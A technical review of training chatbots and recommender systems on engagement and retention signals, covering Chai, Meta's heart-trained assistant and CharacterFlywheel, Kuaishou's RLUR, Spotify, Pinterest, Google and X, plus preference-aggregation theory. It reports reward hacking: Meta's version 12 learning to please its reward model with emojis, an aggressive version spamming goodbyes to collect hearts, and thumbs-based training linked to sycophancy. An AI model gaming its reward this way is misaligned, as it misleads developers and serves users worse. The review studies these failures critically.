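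Conversations became up to 70% longer. Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to this gain, while giving it ten times as many parameters added 5. Choosing among 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but it also multiplied the computation needed for every reply. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

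A 30-day test then compared three kinds of label, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. A reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the response without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer, but raised retention by 24.7%. A label that required both raised retention by 30.3%. Chai used conversation length to approximate retention, but the label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. If these margins are standard errors, the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is only about twice its own standard error, so the order could be partly luck. All three gains over the unassisted chatbot are too large to be explained by luck.

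This is the most direct published evidence that labels on single responses can raise retention. However, the starting model was weak by today's standards, so rejecting its worst replies may have been an easy improvement. The later Chai experiments by Lu and colleagues used the same kind of selection within each of the three small models they mixed.

By contrast, Meta trained its assistant on "Love" reactions (hearts), which are ratings that users give on purpose. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. They trained a reward model on a million responses, and raised the share with a heart from the natural 0.1% to 10%. They checked the model on ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, and its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

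They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 (the moderate version) or 0.3 (the aggressive version). Users gave the moderate version 9.7% more hearts than the version with no reward for hearts, and the aggressive version 28% more. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The significance test treats a million prompts per group as independent, although the same people wrote many of them, so the evidence for the moderate version's gain ($p = 0.034$) is weaker than it looks, though the aggressive version's gain is probably real.

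In offline tests, the moderate version scored about 4% lower on helpfulness and the aggressive one about 16% lower. Both became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

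Training on Chai's continuation label would have the opposite effect, because a reply that ends the conversation counts as a failure. Two plausible measures of satisfaction can therefore lead to opposite habits. Han and colleagues report how their training affected hearts but not retention, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations could easily get more hearts while losing more users.

### Annotators in place of users

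Engagement is the explicit goal of Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but the company relies mainly on paid annotators to train them. Nie and colleagues describe the process, called CharacterFlywheel, which produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. They treat the relationship between a model and the engagement it produces as unknown. Each version provides measurements of engagement near the current model, and a reward model estimates engagement between those measurements.

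The company starts each cycle with conversations from the version in use, removes private and unsafe material, and draws a varied sample in which no character accounts for more than 3% of conversations. Annotators compare two possible replies and pick the more engaging one, and the company trains a 70-billion-parameter reward model on their choices. The developers then generate several replies to each of many recent messages and train the language model to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Next, they train it with reinforcement learning against the reward model. New versions that pass the offline checks go to an A/B test, usually with 10% of users for seven days.

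Users' behaviour plays a smaller part in training than annotators' judgments. Meta built models to predict five signals, including whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes. It ended up using only these two, and only to help select examples for the language model to imitate. Nie and colleagues consider the signals too noisy to be the main basis for training, whereas the company can control the quality of annotators' judgments.

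The cohort outcome still shapes the model through the tests, because the company keeps the changes that worked and builds the next version on them. It uses the tests to choose training methods as well as to decide on releases. For example, reinforcement learning on recent users' messages raised depth (measured over active users only) by 10.6% and breadth (measured over all users in a group) by 1.6%, compared with messages that users had sent to older versions. Giving the characters the ability to send pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting them decide when to send them contributed to a further 2.1% increase.

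Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch improved on their predecessor. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These two figures are probably somewhat too high because they are the best of eight noisy results. Breadth rose in the same tests as depth, so the gains in depth are unlikely to come from light users leaving. But one-week tests are too short to rule out a novelty effect, particularly when a character has just started sending pictures. Engagement also grew over the whole period, partly for reasons other than the model.

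The characters became better at staying in role, and the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But Version 7 solved only 50.5% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on, and its score on one of two programming tests fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. People rarely ask a fictional character to do mathematics or write code, so these losses would barely show up in a test of engagement.

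### When the reward model stops predicting engagement

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Before its release, the reward model for user traffic scored its replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts. The figure for successful versions was typically between 50% and 65%. In the live test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, because the language model had learned to write replies that scored well on the reward model instead of replies that engaged users.

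The winner's curse applies to replies as well as to model versions, so replies selected for high scores will, on average, be worse than their scores suggest. Further optimisation would still bring some real benefit if the errors in the scores were independent, but a reward model's errors are systematic. If it overrates emojis, it overrates them in every reply, and training can add more until the harm outweighs the benefit. The errors also grow as replies become less like those the reward model was trained on.

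Version 12 fits this description. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. On internal traffic, which came from testers and annotators, the reward model preferred version 12's replies only 43.7% of the time. The gap between 70.7% and 43.7% was a sign that the improvement was confined to one kind of data. Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was right on 50.3% of the live-chat comparisons in the October batch, which is about chance. Its successor, which was also trained on that batch, was right on 64.4%.

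Nie and colleagues now want the win rate to stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They also treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning sign. Later versions kept to these limits, and engagement rose again. The 65% ceiling is a sensible precaution, but it is based on eight releases and one failure, and there is no reason to expect the same number to work for another company's reward model.

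A small study of the user signals found further reasons not to use them in reinforcement learning. Users often ignore a helpful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to give long answers instead of asking questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, whose April 2025 update also used thumbs as a reward.

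The other two biases let a reward model predict users' reactions from clues that reveal little about the quality of the latest reply. One clue is the type of conversation, since the share of positive reactions differs between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures. The other is how satisfied the user seemed in earlier messages. All candidate replies to the same message share the same history, so a reward model that relies on these clues is of little use for choosing among them during training.

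Correcting the reward model doesn't always help. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the language model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now also cleans up the prompts.

The other systems had milder versions of the problem. During AdLlama's training, the reward score kept rising after the advertisements became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues monitored this with a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of texts before choosing which stage of the training to use. At Nextdoor, picking the best of five ChatGPT subject lines instead of using a single one raised the average reward score by 42%, but live tests showed no clear benefit over simply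 choosing between two lines. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference in how the experiment stored its subject lines added noise.

A second reward model can reveal errors that come from one particular sample of data, but not a fault in the labels themselves. Any model trained on hearts will correctly learn that goodbyes attract them. The aggressive version of Meta's assistant did receive more hearts, as predicted, so it would have passed even a live test that measured hearts. People found the problem only by reading the replies and checking a separate score for helpfulness.

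### Signals and measured effects

The effects below come from live tests and are relative changes. They have different baselines, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| System and source | Training signal | Grain | Method | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama, Jiang and colleagues | Click-through rates of paired texts | Text-level average | Reward model, then PPO | Click-through rate +6.7% |
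| Nextdoor subject lines, Zeng and colleagues | Click-through rates of paired lines | Text-level average | Reward model chooses between two lines | Sessions +1%, weekly active users +0.4% |
| Lead ranking, *SalesLoop* | Sales results | Single lead | Reinforcement learning for ranking, no text | Conversions +4.7% and +8.7% |
| Javo, Tannenbaum | Progress or exit after a reply | Behaviour after one response | Imitation, then training on pairs without a reward model | Conversion among chatting visitors +21.6% over GPT-5.2 |
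| Chai, Irvine and colleagues | Continuing the chat without asking for a new reply | Behaviour after one response | Reward model chooses among four replies | Day-30 retention +30.3% |
| Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues | Heart reactions | Per-response rating | Reward model combined with helpfulness and safety | Hearts +9.7% or +28% |
| CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues | Annotators' preferences, with some user signals | Per-response rating for training, model-level average for release | Reward model, imitation and reinforcement learning | Breadth up to +8.8%, depth up to +19.4%; version 12 depth −2.9% |

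## What recommender systems show about training for retention

Some recommender systems have learned directly from whether people came back, unlike any of the language models in the previous section. Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or podcasts to show each user. In a typical feed, several models predict how likely the user is to click on, like or share each candidate item. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each item and shows the items with the highest totals first.

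Drawing on a workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) find strong evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with showing posts in chronological order. In 2020 experiments, for example, people who received a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But the platforms don't agree on how to find the ranking weights that bring the most people back. Comparing many settings takes many large, long experiments. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the company can't observe.

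### Charging for the time until return

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe an algorithm that learns these weights from return visits. It is called RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention) and runs on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Each time a user needs more videos, the app sends a request. Eight models score every candidate video for different kinds of feedback, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. RLUR looks at the user's profile, recent behaviour and the candidates, and picks eight weights between 0 and 4. The ranking score of video $j$ is

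$$f(a,x_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{8}a_k\,x_{jk}$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $a_k$ is its weight. The app shows the six videos with the highest scores.

A session lasts from opening the app to leaving it. The cost of session $i$ is the returning time $T_i$, the gap between its last request and the first request of the next session. RLUR tries to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}T_i$$

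with $\gamma=0.95$, so each further session counts 5% less than the one before. Shorter gaps mean more frequent visits.

RLUR charges the whole gap to the session's last request and gives every earlier request a cost of zero. The earlier videos still matter, because a second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future cost of choosing weights $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Training moves each prediction towards a target built from the next one:

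$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\;c_t+\gamma_t\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

At the last request of a session, $c_t$ is the returning time and $\gamma_t$ is 0.95. At all other requests, $c_t$ is 0 and $\gamma_t$ is 1. If the choices at the fifth request of a session tend to be followed by a long returning time, the critic's prediction for that request rises too. The algorithm then adjusts the policy towards weights for which the critic's prediction is low.

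Setting $\gamma_t$ to 1 within a session is unusual, since reinforcement learning normally discounts every step. Suppose each session has 20 requests. With a 5% discount at every request, a gap five sessions ahead would have a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and would have almost no effect on the policy. If the 5% discount applies only between sessions, the weight is 77%.

Returning times also depend heavily on who the user is and what else is going on that day. RLUR therefore divides each gap by a prediction of it. A separate model estimates the probability $q$ that the user will return within a threshold time $T_\beta$, chosen so that 60% of all gaps are shorter. The average gap must be at least $(1-q)\,T_\beta$, and RLUR uses this lower bound as its prediction:

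$$\text{cost}=\min\!\left(\frac{T_i}{(1-q)\,T_\beta},\;3\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is ten hours. A heavy user with an 80% chance of returning within that time has a predicted gap of two hours, and a light user with a 20% chance has a predicted gap of eight. If the heavy user returns after three hours and the light user after twelve, both sessions get a penalty of 1.5, because each gap was 1.5 times as long as predicted. The policy therefore learns from whether people came back sooner than expected.

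The cap of 3 prevents a few long absences from dominating the training, but it also means that the light user's penalty is the same after two days away as after two months. Users who never return produce no gap, and Cai and colleagues describe no rule for assigning them one, although theirs are the departures a company most wants to prevent.

Heavy users open the app more often, so they supply more of the data and would dominate a single policy. RLUR trains separate policies for heavy and light users.

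Because the return cost arrives only once per session, RLUR also learns from immediate rewards. At each request, it adds up the seconds of watch time and the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations to encourage exploration. A second critic predicts these rewards so that they don't distort the estimates of returning time. The policy minimizes the predicted return cost minus the predicted immediate reward, weighted equally. A session's return cost is at most 3, but six videos can easily produce a minute of watch time, which counts as 60. Cai and colleagues don't mention rescaling. Without it, the immediate reward could outweigh the return cost, and RLUR would mainly maximize watch time.

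### What Kuaishou gained

In a live test, Kuaishou used RLUR for one random group of users and weights from the cross-entropy method for another. The cross-entropy method is a common black-box search that tries many settings, keeps those that score best and draws new ones near them. Compared with that method, RLUR raised the number of times people opened the app by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of the gains.

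Cai and colleagues write that even a 0.01% rise in retention is statistically significant on short-video platforms, but they give no margins of error. If next-day retention is about 60%, as in their simulations, detecting a relative rise of 0.053% on a single day takes about 37 million users per arm. Kuaishou can average over many days, but few other companies could measure such a gain.

The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on returning times, because Cai and colleagues don't specify what the black-box search was maximising. Their simulations give some indication. Next-day retention was 58.7% with the search, 59.6% with a basic version of RLUR that considered only the next gap, and 60.1% when that version also counted later gaps. The full algorithm reached 61.8%, so the other techniques, including normalisation and the helper reward, mattered more than counting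 later gaps. The simulated gain over the search was 5.3% in relative terms, about a hundred times the live gain. A chatbot trained on simulated users might likewise improve retention much less among real users than in simulation.

RLUR is the fullest published example of training on retention, but it addressed a much easier problem than training a language model. Its policy set eight weights, while other models processed the videos. It also had a return time for each user and session, so it never had to learn from a cohort's average. The policy randomly varied the weights around its learned values for each request, so every request was a small experiment with a known participant and outcome.

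### Forecasting a slow outcome at Spotify

Kuaishou usually learns within hours whether a user has come back. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later, but a newly released show has no two-month data yet. The "impatient bandit" of Zhang and colleagues predicts this long-term listening from the first days of listening.

For each person who discovers a show, Spotify records whether they listened to it on each of the next 60 days. Each show therefore has 60 unknown numbers, the fraction of all possible listeners who would listen on each day. The researchers used 200 older shows to learn what these numbers usually are and how they vary together. This gives a prior, a forecast for a new show before anyone has heard it. A Bayesian filter then updates the estimates of all 60 numbers, including those for future days, each time another day of data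 arrives.

Suppose the average listener returns to a typical show on 5 of the 60 days, with a standard deviation of 2 days between shows, and first-week listening has a correlation of 0.8 with the total. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above average, and enough people have tried it to measure this precisely, the forecast rises to 6.6 days and its standard deviation falls from 2 days to 1.2. A surrogate index would also predict 6.6, but the filter also tracks the uncertainty.

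For each user, the bandit draws one plausible value for every show from the current forecasts and recommends the show with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, occasionally recommends shows with uncertain forecasts and stops recommending a show once it is clearly worse than others.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the average loss per recommendation on any given day. For a learner that waits 60 days for each complete outcome, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of shows and shrinks as complete records accumulate. Using early data multiplies this limit by a factor that depends on how much the data reveal about a show's long-term average. In the example, the factor is 1.2 divided by 2, so the limit falls by 40% before any 60-day record is complete. If early listening reveals nothing, the factor is 1 and the learner gains nothing over waiting.

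The proof assumes that the prior is correct, and the prior mattered a lot in simulations with Spotify's data. With the prior from older shows, the bandit did almost as well as one that saw all 60 days immediately, but it did about as badly with an uninformative prior as one that waited for all 60 days. A bandit that used only whether people returned on the second day kept making poor recommendations however much data it collected.

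Spotify then ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users, testing the filter on a home-page shelf that suggests unfamiliar podcasts. In both groups, the app ranked shows by the probability that the user would try them, multiplied by the forecast number of days the user would then listen. The control group's forecasts used only complete 60-day records, so every show without them got the same default value. The treatment group's forecasts also used partial records.

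For recently released shows, the filter raised listening days per viewed recommendation by more than 50%, and the share of recommendations that led someone to try the show by nearly 30%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7%, although people tried slightly fewer shows. The number of recommendations stayed about the same. These are very large effects for a mature product, partly because the control system had little information about new shows.

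The tested system always ranked shows by their average forecast and did no deliberate exploration, so the result supports the filter but not the bandit or its regret bound. The test measured listening to a particular show after people saw it on the shelf. Some of that listening may have replaced other podcasts, and the test doesn't show whether people came back to Spotify more often.

### Looking for early signs at Pinterest

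Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images called pins, first searched for actions that predict retention. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers tested about 1,000 possible signals from a single day's behaviour to see which ones came before this change. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, their model correctly identified the regular user 65% to 70% of the time.

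Clicking on many pins was associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user once the researchers adjusted for the number of pins people had seen and compared each person with their own recent habits. Before those adjustments, the association was positive. Saving pins and following long chains of related pins were still associated with a higher chance after the adjustments. People who explored several subjects in depth were also more likely to become regular users, while those who looked briefly at many subjects were less likely to.

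Wang and colleagues turned these findings into "downstream rewards". For each recommended pin, they looked at what the user did during the rest of the session and added up the saves, downloads and screenshots, with less credit for later ones:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the $i$-th later action. The ranking model learned to predict this reward alongside immediate clicks and saves, and the ranking formula included the prediction as another term. An ordinary prediction model can do this without reinforcement learning. The system also rewarded pins on subjects new to the user and penalized pins that people opened and closed almost at once.

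In three- to four-week tests on Pinterest's home feed, rewards based on downloads and screenshots increased the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. Wang and colleagues explain such gains by proposing that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead users to return sooner. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the correlations could arise because keen users do more of everything. But the tests used random assignment, which gives good reason to think that the rewards themselves had a small effect.

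Pinterest's penalty for quickly abandoned pins at first counted any pin closed within one second without further action. Average results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among less active users. A second version lowered the threshold to half a second for those users and kept it at one second for core users. In a month-long test, this version increased meaningful sessions by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, and the number of daily and weekly users changed favourably in both groups. Kuaishou trained two policies because of the same risk that an average improvement would hide a loss for some users.

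### When the long-term result reverses the short-term one

Pinterest found its mistake only by measuring for longer, and long-term measurement also changed Google's view of how many advertisements to show. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied "ads blindness", a decline in users' tendency to click on advertisements after seeing poor ones. Suppose a search page with more advertisements gets 5% more clicks at once, which is all a one-week test would show, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click on any given advertisement. Clicks would end up 3.4% below their original level, since $1.05\times 0.92=0.966$.

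Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the direct effect of the extra advertisements varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and this variation can be larger than the change in habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. After the test, Google shows both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference must come from what people learned during the test. To measure learning while the test is still running, Google also shows the new version to a different random group each day. These people see the same page as the long-term group but have almost no experience of it, so the difference between the two groups shows the effect of experience.

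The studies found that people's willingness to click moves gradually towards a new level, which depends on how relevant the advertisements are and how good the pages behind them are. Google used the results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements. It then halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, which benefited both users and the business. Each data point required a study of about three months, so even Google had very little data to train on. Simple models worked best, and none could reliably predict the effects of changes to the page's design.

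YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. As with Facebook's removal of its quality rules, the reversal followed a change in the quality of what people saw.

### What people return to and what they say they want

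Even a correct long-term measurement of retention doesn't show whether users approve of what brings them back. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about this in February 2023. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

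The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

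The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users are. Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered the roughly twenty tweets by each person's answers, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same.

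*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason for the mismatch. The study followed 715 Americans on X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024, and used a language model to label the basic values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those that the ranking amplified. This mismatch in values was greater for Democrats. In a replication, the correlation with amplified values was slightly positive for Republicans.

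People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but their replies were much less consistent with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the ranking will show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported it. Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to such content in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier also wrote that X had since increased the predictor's weight fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that this had reduced the problem.

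A single weight in a ranking formula can therefore cause considerable harm. RLUR also sets a weight for predicted comments, and if arguments in the comments brought people back, it would learn to raise that weight.

Retention and users' stated wishes don't always conflict. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts. Several reported that at least one of these predictions was correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this correlation.

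### What carries over to language models

Spotify's filter could learn a lot about each podcast because every listener hears the same show, and even the least popular show in the data had 2,400 listeners. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so the method would suit things that stay fixed across many conversations, such as the characters on Chai or Meta's apps. A company could use what a new character's first users do in a week to forecast how many people will still be talking to it after 60 days. The method would work less well for model versions. Spotify learned its prior from 200 shows, whereas Meta had produced only 15 versions of its character model by April 2025, and each new version may change the relation between early and late use.

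A recommender also chooses from existing items. If it overvalues angry posts, it can show only the ones that people have written, although writers adapt over time. A language model can write whatever the reward model overvalues, and may do so within a single training run, as version 12 of Meta's characters did with emojis. Results from recommender systems therefore provide little evidence about how reliable a retention signal remains when a model that writes its own text is strongly optimised for it.

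The small action space is the hardest advantage to reproduce. RLUR's critic had to learn how returning time varies with eight weights, while a critic for a chatbot would have to judge any possible reply. A company could make the problem smaller by having the chatbot write several candidate replies and having fixed models score each one for qualities such as accuracy, brevity and warmth. A small policy would then learn from return visits how much weight to give each score for each user. Chai already selected among candidates, but with a single score, and Meta set the weights on helpfulness, safety and hearts by hand. The policy could only choose among the candidate replies, using qualities the developers had chosen. The developers could also inspect its weights, and X's experience with replies suggests that they should.

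Pinterest's method is easier to apply to chatbots because it needs only records of what each user did later. A chatbot company could look for early actions that predict retention, such as returning to a saved answer or continuing a project, and train a reward model to predict them. Pinterest's reversal on clicks shows that the company should first adjust for how much each person uses the product. The predictions would still be surrogates for retention, so the company would have to confirm any gain with a live test.

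Large chatbot services have enough users for such tests, but smaller ones could detect only gains much larger than Kuaishou's. A chatbot with obvious faults may still have room for gains that large, as Chai's did. If chatbots develop as feeds did, the gains will shrink as the products mature. Feedback is also slower for chatbots that people open once a week. Even at Kuaishou, where most returns happen within hours, the policy changed enough in the meantime to make training unstable, so Cai and colleagues designed RLUR to give less weight to data that no longer matched the current policy.

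Google's experimental design would work for chatbots with few changes. After a long test of two versions, a company would give both groups the same model for a month and compare how often they returned and whether they still checked its answers. Any difference would show what people had learned from the earlier versions, for example to rely on the chatbot more or to trust it less.

Returning time is a more questionable measure for a chatbot than for a video app. People open Kuaishou for entertainment and can always watch another video. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap may stay away for a month because the first answer worked. RLUR's formula would give that conversation the maximum penalty if the person had been expected back the next day.

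## Averaging over users who want different things

Suppose an update to the invented chatbot raises seven-day retention by one percentage point for 95% of users and lowers it by ten points for the other 5%. The average changes by

$$0.95\times 1-0.05\times 10=0.45\text{ points}$$

A test with 630,000 users per arm would easily detect a gain of this size, and the company would ship the update. If both groups started at 20% retention, the smaller group would have lost half of its returning users.

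An update that gave everyone 0.45 points would produce the same average. The company can tell the two cases apart only if it looks at the 5% separately. Even then it learns about groups rather than individuals, because nobody knows what a person who saw one version would have done with the other.

### Whose satisfaction moves the average

A retention average counts every return equally, but it doesn't count everyone's satisfaction equally. Suppose user $i$'s chance of returning, $p_i$, depends on that user's satisfaction $s_i$ through the same logistic curve that turns scores into choices in the Bradley-Terry model. The slope of this curve is

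$$\frac{dp_i}{ds_i}=p_i(1-p_i)$$

A small change to the model that alters each user's satisfaction by $\Delta s_i$ then changes the average over $N$ users by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta s_i$$

The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for someone with a 50% chance of returning, under 0.05 for someone with a 95% chance, and about 0.01 for someone with a 1% or 99% chance. Training on retention therefore mostly serves undecided users and does little for loyal users or those who are almost sure to leave.

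For example, suppose half of a chatbot's users are loyal, with a 95% chance of returning, and half are undecided, with a 50% chance. An update lowers the loyal users' satisfaction by 0.4 and raises the undecided users' satisfaction by 0.1. Retention falls from 95% to 92.7% among loyal users and rises from 50% to 52.5% among undecided users. Average retention rises by 0.1 percentage points, even though average satisfaction falls.

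Loyal users gain weight in the average as they become less loyal. Five such updates in a row would bring their retention down to 72%, and the fifth would lower it by seven percentage points, compared with two for the first. A company that tests every update would eventually notice, but only after shipping several that made the product worse for its best customers. Some users never gain weight, such as an employee who will open the chatbot next week however bad its answers are because the firm requires it.

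*The Tyranny of the Marginal User*, a 2023 essay by Ivan Vendrov that Rosano reposted, makes a similar complaint about consumer apps. It argues that a company with a billion users cares about the next person it might gain or lose, and that loyal users leave so slowly that the team responsible will have been promoted before they do. *eternalizing septembers* turns the argument into an economic model in which a profit-maximising platform can have reason to spoil its own community. The logistic calculation supports the essay's point about loyal users. But it gives almost no weight to people with little interest in the product, so the user who matters most is someone who is wavering rather than the least attentive user.

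All of this assumes that a unit of satisfaction means the same for everyone and that the curve is logistic. Other S-shaped curves would change the exact weights, but they are also flat at both ends.

### How ratings pool disagreement

Ratings have a different bias. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns when its raters disagree and it doesn't know who they are. They call the missing information hidden context. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of possible responses. If the training data compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

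$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them. Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. With invented values for three possible responses, the reward model ranks the most valuable one last:

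| Response | Value to the well-off 80% | Value to the poorer 20% | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Interview tips | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant information | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

If the grant were worth 2,000 to the poorer students instead of 20, the comparisons would be the same. Each rater can only pick one response over another, so a preference based on taste counts as much as one based on being able to afford university.

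The Borda count can also give a different result from majority rule. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B ranks first. B wins 72.5% of its comparisons because everyone prefers it to C, while A wins only 55%. Without C in the data, A would rank first. A developer can therefore change which response the reward model scores highest by adding a response that nobody ranks first.

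Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons usually ranks responses by their average value if the disagreement among raters follows the same random pattern for every response. They also prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They point out, though, that ignoring strong preferences can be good, because a model that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

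The outcome also depends on how strongly training pushes the model to maximise the raters' score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reproduces its raters' pooled choices without maximising their score. If everyone's preferences are a weighted sum of the same known features, this model affects each person, on average, the same way as picking a rater at random for every question and following that rater's choice. A minority of 20% then gets its way about a fifth of the time. A model that maximises the score instead gives the Borda winner every time.

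### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. Each user in their model has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\beta u$ as the score. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people pick what is better for them. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

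$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta=10$ this is 5. The proof uses a population in which 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 95.2% get 0 from the special response and 0.01 from every other one. The minority nearly always picks the special response. The majority has only a slight preference, so it picks the alternative just 52.5% of the time. The two effects cancel, and every comparison comes out 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

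Ordinary preference training can do worse than this limit. Without a drift penalty, its worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. If the policy must stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The reward model gives each response one score, and one set of scores can't fit the choices of people who disagree, so it fits the most common comparisons best. Staying close to the starting model may then force the policy to choose between responses that raters seldom compared with each other, whose scores are the least accurate. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in direct comparisons.

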